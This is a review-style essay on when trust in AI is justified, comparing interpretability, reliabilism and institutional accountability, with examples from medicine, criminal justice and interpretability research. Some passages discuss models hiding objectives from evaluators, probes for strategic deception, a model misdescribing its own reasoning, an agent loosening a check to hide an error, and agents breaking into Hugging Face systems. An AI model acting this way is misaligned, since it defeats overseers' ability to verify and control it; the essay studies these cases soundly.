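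The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with these conditions received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate also looked odd. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk hosted by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model contained no rules about them.

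A defender of testing could answer that the project merely used the wrong test. Randomly assigning some asthmatic patients to stay home would have exposed the problem, but it would have been unethical. A safer test is easier to design once people know which patients to worry about, and the researchers knew that only because they had read the rule.

The case supports the value of inspection more clearly than the need to understand the system one uses. Researchers read a different model trained on the same data and inferred that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, but nobody looked inside the network. The researchers also needed medical knowledge to recognise the rule as dangerous. Inspection gave Caruana and colleagues only suspicions about chest pain and lung disease, which they wanted to investigate before changing the model.

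### Interpretable models in place of explanations

Rudin concludes more generally that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly, instead of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no sound basis for trusting either model.

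An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used only those two could have produced similar scores, and the approximation could not establish whether COMPAS depended on race.

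Rudin disputes a common reason for accepting black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for data with meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because they revealed errors in the data that the team could then correct. Buijsman reports that later studies also found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability.

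Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

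The comparison is less useful as evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. So the three rules show that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but they don't show that a network's complexity is unnecessary. Rudin's other examples include medical scores and image classifiers, which are much narrower than a language model that answers questions on any subject.

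Her proposed mandate would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals would permit some opaque systems, so they fall short of a rule that trust always requires understanding.

### What a model has understood

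Where no interpretable substitute exists, people who hold this view can withhold trust or try to find out how the opaque system works. Ning Fan's *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) supports withholding trust. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that unexplainable systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Fan is responding to Baron, who denies in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI require explainability. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

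Fan's conclusion goes further than the argument from new situations. That argument concerns what people can know about an opaque system, whereas Fan's title concerns whether the system is trustworthy at all. If trustworthiness is the capability to keep a contract, an opaque system can have it without anyone knowing. Fan's conclusion therefore requires another premise, either that a system is trustworthy only if people can tell that it is, or that the contract includes being explainable. The second premise is reasonable for a program that helps a judge, who has to give reasons for a sentence, but less obviously so for one that sorts mail.

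Queloz and Beckmann, who try to find out what happens inside the model, argue that a doctor deciding whether to trust its diagnosis has to judge what it has understood, even if she avoids the word "understood". If she asks only whether the model's "pattern-matching" is reliable, she still has to ask whether it follows the causes of the disease or superficial wording. She might check whether the model's answers would change if the causes changed, or whether its diagnosis fits what it says about treatment. Both checks test abilities that philosophers commonly use to define understanding.

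The doctor could check many of these abilities by asking varied questions, so this part of the argument does not yet show that anyone must look inside the model. Queloz and Beckmann therefore add that only something that persists in the model from case to case can justify trusting it in a new case. A defender of testing can agree that such a basis must exist but deny that people have to know what it is. Inspection can add evidence about which basis a particular model has.

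They call the right kind of basis "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that corresponds closely enough to the relevant facts and relations in the subject. In one experiment they discuss, Lindsey and colleagues told Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's leading answer was visual disturbances, which is correct if the woman has preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

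The model could have produced this answer by associating the words in the question directly with the words in the answer. To test this, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with units that each tend to represent one concept, and calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones. They found a path from the symptoms through units representing preeclampsia to the answer. When they suppressed those units, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. This is good evidence that the representation of preeclampsia helped produce the answer, but it concerns one question, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it warrants only local trust.

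A more general mechanism can support broader trust. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 to February. Someone who knows this has reason to expect correct answers to similar questions that nobody has tested, provided the model uses the same mechanism for them.

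Inspecting a system's internal states can also correct a judgement based on its failures. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan, and its errors implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it had not learned the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and a co-author later recovered an accurate map from the network's internal states and traced the errors to a faulty mechanism for locating the taxi on it. A developer who believed the first diagnosis would try to teach the network the map instead of fixing that mechanism.

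For Queloz and Beckmann, the main complication is that language models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel. A sound mechanism warrants trust only if it is activated correctly in the case at hand and controls the output. In one model, researchers found a mechanism that correctly judged whether arguments were logically valid, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the premises often overrode it. Conversely, a crude shortcut may be one part of a sound method. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, about 92, with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, which are too complex for anyone to reconstruct in full. Queloz and Beckmann reply that people often need to investigate only how a model does one type of task.

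### Safety claims that tests cannot verify

The argument is strongest when a system might behave differently because someone is testing it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply it to three claims about advanced AI: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the early steps towards a loss of human control, and that its capacity to cause catastrophe is bounded. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same test results as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

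They think testing is enough to show that a model has a certain ability, or to bound its bias and errors under specified conditions. The difficulty arises when a developer has to show that the model does not have something inside it.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators usually have. Evaluators can mostly question a model and read its documentation. Verifying the three claims would also require access to the model's internal activations, and for some methods to its weights and a version from before safety training. Of the 21, Seth and Sankarapu found that Singapore's AI Verify best matched the access evaluators have. It is a testing scheme that mostly covers measurable properties such as bias and robustness.

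The size of this gap depends on how one reads the laws. California's SB-53 requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such reports are meaningful only if developers can establish, for example, that a model has no tendencies towards loss of control. They acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to demand careful procedures because proof is unattainable. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts.

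For a remedy, they propose that developers supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- **Linear probes.** A simple classifier reads the model's activations and detects whether they carry a given concept, such as deception.
- **Activation patching.** Researchers replace activations at one place in the model with those from another input, and observe whether its behaviour changes.
- **Comparison before and after training.** Researchers check whether the structure that supports a safe behaviour appeared during safety training.

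An independent evaluator would repeat the analyses on secure hardware and publish the results even if the analyses failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and limited patching feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they do not consider the full set of analyses feasible yet for the largest models.

The best evidence for this view is a 2025 study in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Proponents also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools uncovered a model's hidden objective more successfully than a team without access to the model's data. The contest does not show how much of their success came from the tools and how much from the data. The probes deserve trust because they succeeded on examples whose answers the researchers knew, which is an extrinsic ground.

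The proposed pilot also covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It leaves out the claim that a model has no hidden objective of any kind, which can't be checked that way. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap, and say that governments should demand less ambitious claims if the pilot fails.

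### What the view has to establish

If trust requires understanding how a system reasons, that understanding must be true. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, which it had not used. Anyone who trusted its arithmetic because of that explanation would have done so for a false reason. Analyses of a model's internals avoid this error because they don't rely on the model's own account, but they are approximations, and researchers disagree about how far to believe them.

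Someone must also be able to gain this understanding. A doctor cannot trace the computation behind a diagnosis during an appointment, and a company might refuse to let outsiders try. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that developers could one day publish reports certifying that sound circuitry governs a model's work on certain tasks. The developers' researchers would have an intrinsic ground for trust, while a doctor who relied on these reports would have an extrinsic one. Buijsman sets a weaker requirement, under which hospitals may use an opaque system if it only supports the people who decide and they can explain the final decision without referring to it.

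Finally, people must understand the system well enough to predict the failures that matter. This is difficult even for models designed to be readable. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They could not present it in full, so they explained its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that contributed most to each. That may help a doctor treat those three patients, but a dangerous pattern like the asthma rule could still be among the thousands of terms nobody has read.

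## The case that proven reliability is enough

A hospital can count how often the readmission model's predictions come true, although nobody will read all 4,456 of the model's terms. On the rival view, this kind of evidence can justify acting on a system's outputs even if nobody knows how the system computes them. Defenders of this view have to explain what makes the evidence good enough, because the neural networks in the pneumonia project also had high scores.

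### Success without a known mechanism

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments shown to work, even when no one could explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although researchers are unsure why it helps. Evidence that patients improved justified both practices, whereas theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it reaches its results.

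The comparison with drugs supports some kinds of evidence more than others. Regulators usually expect a new drug to succeed in randomized trials. The pneumonia networks had no such trials, and researchers scored them on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. The mammography software fits London's argument much better because the MASAI trial was randomized. Even then, a developer can change a program overnight, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same.

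Baron's claim is more general. According to Robertson, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis", meaning good evidence from past cases about future ones. Baron accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanations, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. Baier's account of trust suggests a possible reason. Someone who expects good will from a friend needs some idea of the friend's motives, which an explanation of the friend's conduct may reveal, whereas a doctor who expects only accuracy from a program can look at its results.

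Robertson defends this view against Fan's objection about opacity. Baron has the better case, because opacity blocks only one way of learning what a system can do. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) avoids the dispute by arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it. Its example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins. The case for relying on the network depends on whether empirical tests have established its reliability for the task and whether the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust.

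Duede objects that past success alone may not be a sound basis for trust. Juan Durán has done the most to describe what else that basis should include.

### Two definitions of a justified belief

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* compares the problem with one in mathematics. No one can check every natural number, yet mathematicians establish facts about all of them by using methods such as proof by induction. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can likewise be justified in believing the result of a computation too long for anyone to survey, if the process that produced it is reliable. They name four sources of reliability:

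- verification and validation, which check that a program calculates correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with a definition based on transparency. Under the transparency definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Under Durán's definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time, which he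 says requires people to have designed, coded and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators.

He applies both definitions to BenevolentAI, a search system for biomedical knowledge. In 2020 researchers used it to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency would justify belief in this result by citing the system's graph of relations between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. A reliabilist would cite how people built and tested the system and how other scientists received the result.

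Durán follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method is one that would usually succeed if used on an appropriate range of cases. He therefore does not equate reliability with a good record, since a program that has so far been used only on easy cases may have a perfect record and still be unreliable.

It is less clear whether the indicators are only evidence of reliability or part of what reliability is. If they are only evidence, a doctor who uses an excellent but untested model is justified. The same verdict about BonJour's clairvoyant was a problem for Goldman. If the indicators are required, the doctor is not justified, because nobody has tested the model. Durán's wording ("must have been specified") suggests that they are required, though the doctor herself would not need to know about them.

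### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One is technical performance, which covers accuracy and error rates as well as how developers collect data, choose settings and test the program on unfamiliar cases. If a program predicts the course of a disease, for example, developers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. The history of a method also counts. BenevolentAI uses a search technique that explores the most promising path first, and this technique had already worked well on similar graphs.

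Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could have noticed all these weaknesses without finding the faults.

Durán's next type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well a system incorporates scientific theories, concepts and expert judgement. BenevolentAI draws on genetics, studies of disease and models of how drugs act. Durán imagines a version that uses none of this and suggests a drug purely from patterns in data. Researchers would not be justified in believing its suggestion until they had related it to what they knew about COVID-19 and run clinical trials.

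Experts also have to decide what the concepts in a program mean. A developer can easily define "health" by statistical norms for the human body, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful would call some people unhealthy whom the program classifies as healthy. Choices like these can make a system reliable in only some places. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations for cancer patients often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

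Durán calls the remaining type the social construction of reliability. He means the work researchers do to replicate results, dispute them and decide when to accept them, not just a shared belief that a system is reliable. After the announcement about baricitinib, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The BenevolentAI researchers largely agreed, and the debate helped establish which patients the result held for.

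Durán considers good technical performance and sound scientific practice necessary but not enough, even together. He offers no rule for weighing indicators or settling conflicts between them, and he expects some to lose their value as methods change. Two careful hospitals could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a system is reliable. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) proposes institutions that could make such judgements more uniform, including common standards, outside audits, and validation before and after a system's release. These are meant for cases where explaining a system is technically or economically unfeasible.

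### An accurate classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example of the gap between accuracy and reliability is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals. About 1,120 of the roughly 1,850 photographs they used showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network relied on facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

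The face classifier performed very well, with an AUC of 0.954. Durán describes this as classifying faces correctly about 95% of the time, although AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of cases.

Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network was fitting noise. They randomly assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" to the photographs and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, close to chance. They later changed the network's architecture and retrained every layer, and its accuracy stayed high. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

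The random-label test is good evidence that the original groups of photographs differed, because the network failed when there was no difference to find. But the test cannot show what the difference was. If the photographs of convicted people came from different sources than the others, the network might have learned to recognise how each group's pictures were taken.

Durán judges the network unreliable despite its technical performance. It used no theory of crime and no knowledge from people who study crime. Yet what counts as criminal depends on laws, and explanations of crime draw on economic and social conditions. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Developers can also raise an accuracy score by choosing convenient data and adjusting a network's settings.

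Durán writes that Wu and Zhang's belief is unjustified however accurate the network is, but this does not follow from his definition as easily as he suggests. He defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are mostly true. A network that really did identify criminals across an appropriate range of cases would meet that definition, even with no theory of crime behind it.

It is more convincing to say that the score never measured the network's ability to identify criminals. The labels recorded whom the authorities had convicted or were looking for, which depends on policing as well as on what people did. About 40% of the photographs also showed people labelled criminal, a higher share than in ordinary life. Suppose that the network correctly classified 95% of criminals and 95% of innocent people, and that police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 criminals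 and 495 innocent people, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent. On this reading, accuracy still matters most, and the other indicators help people judge whether test accuracy will hold in actual use.

Durán also uses Wu and Zhang's case to argue against transparency. He argues that they could justify their outputs only by appealing to the functions that computed them, which would be circular. But the accuracy score they relied on is evidence about behaviour and belongs among Durán's own indicators of technical performance. Someone who looked inside the network and found that it judged people by the curve of their mouths would have a strong reason to reject it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could argue this way.

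### Where the indicators get their force

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three difficulties for the theory. One is how warrant passes from the indicators to a system's outputs. Skilled programmers sometimes write faulty programs, and scientific communities sometimes accept false results, so the theory needs to explain why skill and acceptance should count in favour of a particular output.

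Durán mentions Alvarado's critique only in passing, but his microscope analogy bears on it. People consider a microscope reliable because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can judge what the users report. None of these guarantees a correct observation, but together they give good reason to expect one.

The analogy is limited because optics explains why a well-made lens gives an accurate image, but nobody has an equally good theory of why a trained neural network should be right about new cases. The indicators therefore need empirical support. People would have a reason to use them as a guide if systems with many indicators failed less often than systems with few. Durán supports the indicators with individual cases but does not compare failure rates.

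Alvarado also argues that an artefact's reliability depends on its own features. A microscope works because of its lenses, and scientific debate would not improve a bad lens. A reliabilist can accept this and still deny that users must know about the lenses, because what makes an instrument reliable can differ from the evidence that it is reliable.

Some of Durán's indicators concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it incorporates a sound model of disease, and others may depend on inspection. He cites Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia research as a case in which good technical performance and scientific practice were not enough, because doctors assumed that the predictions reflected the same standard of care for everyone. Researchers recognised that problem only after reading the rule about asthma in a model they could inspect, so the social process that is supposed to make inspection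 unnecessary relied on it in this case.

The remaining challenge is what Alvarado calls error-related opacity, which can make it hard to find the source of a mistake. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes that when deep learning fails, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, matches each of Pearl's possibilities to a type of indicator. Miscalculations point to a weakness in technical performance, and flawed methods to a weakness in scientific practice. A change in the environment may involve either technical performance or users' expectations. Investigators who know what kind of error occurred can then tell which indicator to repair, though identifying the kind of error may be the hard part when the system is opaque.

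### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that some errors are too rare to affect a system's success rate but so serious that people should no longer consider the system reliable. Durán illustrates the argument with a facial recognition program that identifies suspects and is almost always right. If it misidentified one person, Humphreys would no longer consider it reliable, even though its success rate would have hardly changed.

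In 1996, for example, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its guidance software had tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold values above 32,767, and the number was too large. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

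Durán answers the objection with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising a judgement of reliability. One deals with bad luck, such as a random hardware fault. He suggests rerunning the program under similar conditions, because a serious error that recurs almost certainly has a systematic cause. This would identify some accidents, but most ordinary programs repeat any mistake that comes from their code, and some events, such as a particular rocket launch, can't be repeated.

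If circumstances have changed, Durán recommends suspending the judgement. A face-recognition program may become unreliable when people start wearing surgical masks, and reliable again when they stop or when developers adapt it. If people have been relying on the wrong indicator, they have to give it up once a better one is available. Durán counts Ariane 5 as a case of the wrong indicator, because the engineers needed one that accounted for the larger numbers.

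Sometimes an indicator is missing because nobody thought of the problem. NarxCare, a program that American doctors use to assess patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions appeared under her name. For such cases, Durán gives extra weight to scrutiny by the people concerned, who may override any earlier judgement about the system. He limits this scrutiny to critical outputs, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the program. He calls this approach a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge.

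These conditions mostly help people after an error is discovered. Durán says he aims to protect the judgement of reliability, and he leaves the prevention of errors to others. A police force deciding whether to buy a face-recognition program has to estimate in advance how often it will make serious errors and how much harm they will do. If the program is right in 99.9% of cases, it will make about a thousand mistakes in a million identifications. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for bringing criminal charges.

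It seems simpler to say that criminal charges require more reliability than this program has. On this view, Humphreys is right that the seriousness of errors matters, but a single error need not settle the question. Durán similarly argues that baricitinib's dangers for patients with poor immunity do not make BenevolentAI's result wrong for everyone else. He also worries that Humphreys's standard requires more certainty than any theory can provide. In practice, though, showing that serious errors are very rare can take an enormous number of tests.

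### Which process, and over which cases

Every claim about reliability is about a type of process, but the process behind any particular belief belongs to many types at once. A radiologist who accepts a program's reading of a scan is relying on a computer, on this particular program, and on this program's readings of scans from an old machine. Each type may have a different success rate, so reliabilists need a reason to choose one. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

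Buijsman asks over what range of cases we should measure reliability. He considers a person who believes whatever an image-recognition program outputs and knows little else about it. Almost every such program is unreliable over all possible inputs, many of which are meaningless static. Realistic images can cause errors too. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues found that a program misclassified familiar vehicles in 97% of possible poses, for example calling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Yet similar programs work well on the images people normally give them, and Buijsman thinks people can be justified in believing those outputs.

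One solution would be to define the process more narrowly, as believing the program about ordinary photographs. But if any factor that affects accuracy can define a new process, we can define processes so narrowly that calling them reliable means nothing. For example, multiplying numbers by adding them gives the right answer for 2 × 2 and the wrong one for nearly everything else, yet "using addition to multiply 2 by 2" would count as a perfectly reliable process.

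Buijsman instead keeps the process broad and restricts the cases used to measure its reliability. These should involve beliefs with similar content, and inputs that differ from the actual one only in modest and plausible ways. If a program reports a hammer, the relevant cases are similar images that it calls hammers or that contain hammers. Its performance on computer screens doesn't matter, because programs can be good at recognising one kind of object and bad at another. The range must also be large enough to exclude flukes such as 2 × 2. Finally, the success must not be accidental. A program can meet this condition if its training prepared it for cases of this kind.

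The proposal gives sensible results for programs that work better for some people than for others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces by gender. Accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women, a difference that an average over all faces would hide. On Buijsman's account, a user could be justified in believing such a program's output about a white man but not about a darker-skinned woman.

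Evaluators still have to decide which cases are similar. Two chest X-rays may look almost identical except that one contains the word "portable", but that word could greatly change the output of a network that has learned to use it. To choose the right measure of similarity, evaluators may therefore need to know which features affect the network's output, and this partly requires knowing how the network works. Buijsman doesn't specify exactly how wide the range should be or fully explain what makes success non-accidental.

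His account also allows a user's belief to be justified even if the user cannot tell that it is. A person who sees only the gender program's outputs has the same evidence in both cases and cannot tell which outputs to believe. To use the program responsibly, that person needs someone else to measure its accuracy for each group and report the results honestly.

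## The case that trust belongs to accountable people and institutions

Most people, like the user of the gender program, have not inspected or tested the AI systems they use and have to depend on others to do so. Some writers conclude that trust properly belongs to the people and organisations that build, test, license and answer for a system, and that the system itself is only something to rely on.

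### Machines and responsibility

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts that AI meets several conditions for trust. People can be confident that a system will do something, believe it competent to do it, and be vulnerable if it fails. But Ryan holds that AI has neither good will in Baier's sense nor a commitment that others could blame it for breaking. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behavior, but they have no reason to trust him.

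Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, also appeals to blame. If a program misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, he argues, it makes no sense to blame the program, so people would look to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley considers only trust between individuals, but Ryan also discusses organisations. Ryan writes that eBay users rely on the site's algorithms but trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets companies avoid responsibility, for instance if a carmaker blames a crash on its software's decision.

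*Beyond the algorithm* describes one reply, from the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. They hold that an AI system has obligations that derive from its function, and that it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil them. A program designed to find tumours is supposed to find them, so people can hold it to that standard as well as predict what it will do. This makes it less odd to call a program trustworthy, but a program that fails still cannot apologise or pay compensation. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to those who made and deployed it. If so, part of the dispute is about words, and the practical issue is who must answer for failures.

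In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) proposes making the social and technical arrangements around AI worthy of trust, instead of concentrating on the software. He also defends transparency as necessary for trust, but he says current methods do little to make neural networks clear to most observers. A patient can more easily find out who tested a program and who is responsible for it than what its internal numbers represent.

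Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply a similar idea to the general public. Most people are subject to AI without choosing it, often without noticing, and no one could assess every system that affects them. Knowles and Richards argue that the public has good reason to trust AI only if regulators make rules for it, have the power to enforce them, and visibly punish those who break them. They distinguish this trust in the system of rules and enforcement from trust in the companies that make or use AI.

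On their account, people judge institutions partly by signs, such as a doctor's white coat. These signs can mislead, as in the case of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist. A sign warrants trust only if someone who failed the institution's checks would lose it. Surveys of public trust cannot establish that the checks work. *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it, and others because they think those institutions are corrupt and hope machines will do better.

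### Authorising a use without opening the box

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) consider what officials should require before permitting a particular use of AI. They agree that inspecting a system's mechanism provides useful evidence, but they think it is a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for permission.

Proponents of this view argue that inspecting an AI system is unnecessary when people can check its outputs independently. A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein without knowing why a program suggested it. Inspection is also insufficient, because a hospital could use a fully transparent program on the wrong patients, without monitoring the results or giving patients a way to object.

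Konrad and colleagues add that understanding a fault does not always enable people to correct it. In a clinical study, Basu and colleagues could detect information about hazards inside a language model far more often than that information affected the model's answers, a gap of 53 percentage points. This is good evidence that inspection alone does not make a system safe. But a hospital that learned of such a gap would have an excellent reason not to use the model, so the study also shows the value of inspection. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection may be necessary where nothing else gives a reliable signal, and that it is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. Inspection is therefore "unnecessary" only for uses that have some other adequate check.

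Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI systems to surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing how her brain produces each decision. It relies on her training and examinations, records of her results, the threat of malpractice claims, and a procedure for ending her right to practise. Examiners may ask her to explain a disease, but this tests her knowledge without revealing how she reaches her judgements. Konrad and colleagues want comparable arrangements for AI, and some philosophers consider it a double standard to demand more.

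However, a surgeon's licence works partly by deterrence, and software has no career to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical check, which would hide the error. A scientist tempted to do this knows that it might damage her future, but the agent has no such stake. The law can make the laboratory pay afterwards, which gives it a reason to be careful, but something else has to stop the agent from loosening the check in the first place.

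DeBardeleben discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one individually directed the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The case supports holding people responsible, but their responsibility did not prevent the break-in. DeBardeleben concludes that organisations must turn their responsibility into controls that operate in advance, such as limits on what an agent can change and ways to reverse its actions.

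### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues think officials should authorise a specific use by a named organisation rather than a model in general, because AI is often good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly.

For each use, they propose reporting six components under the name Verification Coverage. A component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

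VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A zero on any required component therefore blocks authorisation, however good the others are. For example, a hospital might use a program at night to flag X-rays that may show a collapsed lung.

| Component | What it covers | The imagined hospital | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much actual use falls within the authorised use | 98% of the images are adult chest X-rays, as authorised | 1 |
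| Verifier strength | Whether there is a sound way to check outputs | A radiologist reads every image by the next morning | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether the organisation detects failures and changes after release | Nobody compares the program's results with the radiologists' over time | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Whether a named party is responsible | The head of radiology is responsible | 1 |
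| Contestability | Whether people affected can get reasons and appeal | Patients can request a review, and the hospital records the outcome and the time taken | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Whether there are set triggers and procedures for withdrawal | The head of radiology must stop using the program within a day if it misses over 8% of collapsed lungs | 1 |

The average is high, at 5/6 (about 0.83), but the minimum is 0, so the hospital does not get authorisation. This seems right, because the lack of monitoring also undermines another component. The head of radiology would not know that the program had started to miss more than 8% of collapsed lungs, and so would never withdraw it. If the hospital begins a statistically sound monthly comparison, the minimum rises to 1.

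The hospital could score 1 with a program that often failed, because all six components could be in place and the monitoring would just record the failures. Konrad and colleagues intend the scores to appear beside measures of capability, and they say that passing only allows officials to consider a use. Scoring each component as 0 or 1 also leaves much to whoever decides what counts as "sufficiently documented", and the strict rule offers little protection if evaluators accept paperwork too easily.

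*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that treating trust as certified compliance favours institutions and developers over users and communities. Contestability partly answers this objection, because a patient who can appeal has some influence over the hospital. But other people still decide what the program is for and which errors matter.

Konrad and colleagues also rate how well existing rules, mostly American, cover the six components in five fields. No field rates high on all six, and only autonomous systems and critical infrastructure rate high on monitoring, largely because companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Criminal justice rates low on four components. The ratings are Konrad and colleagues' judgements, not measurements.

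### What an official authorisation is evidence of

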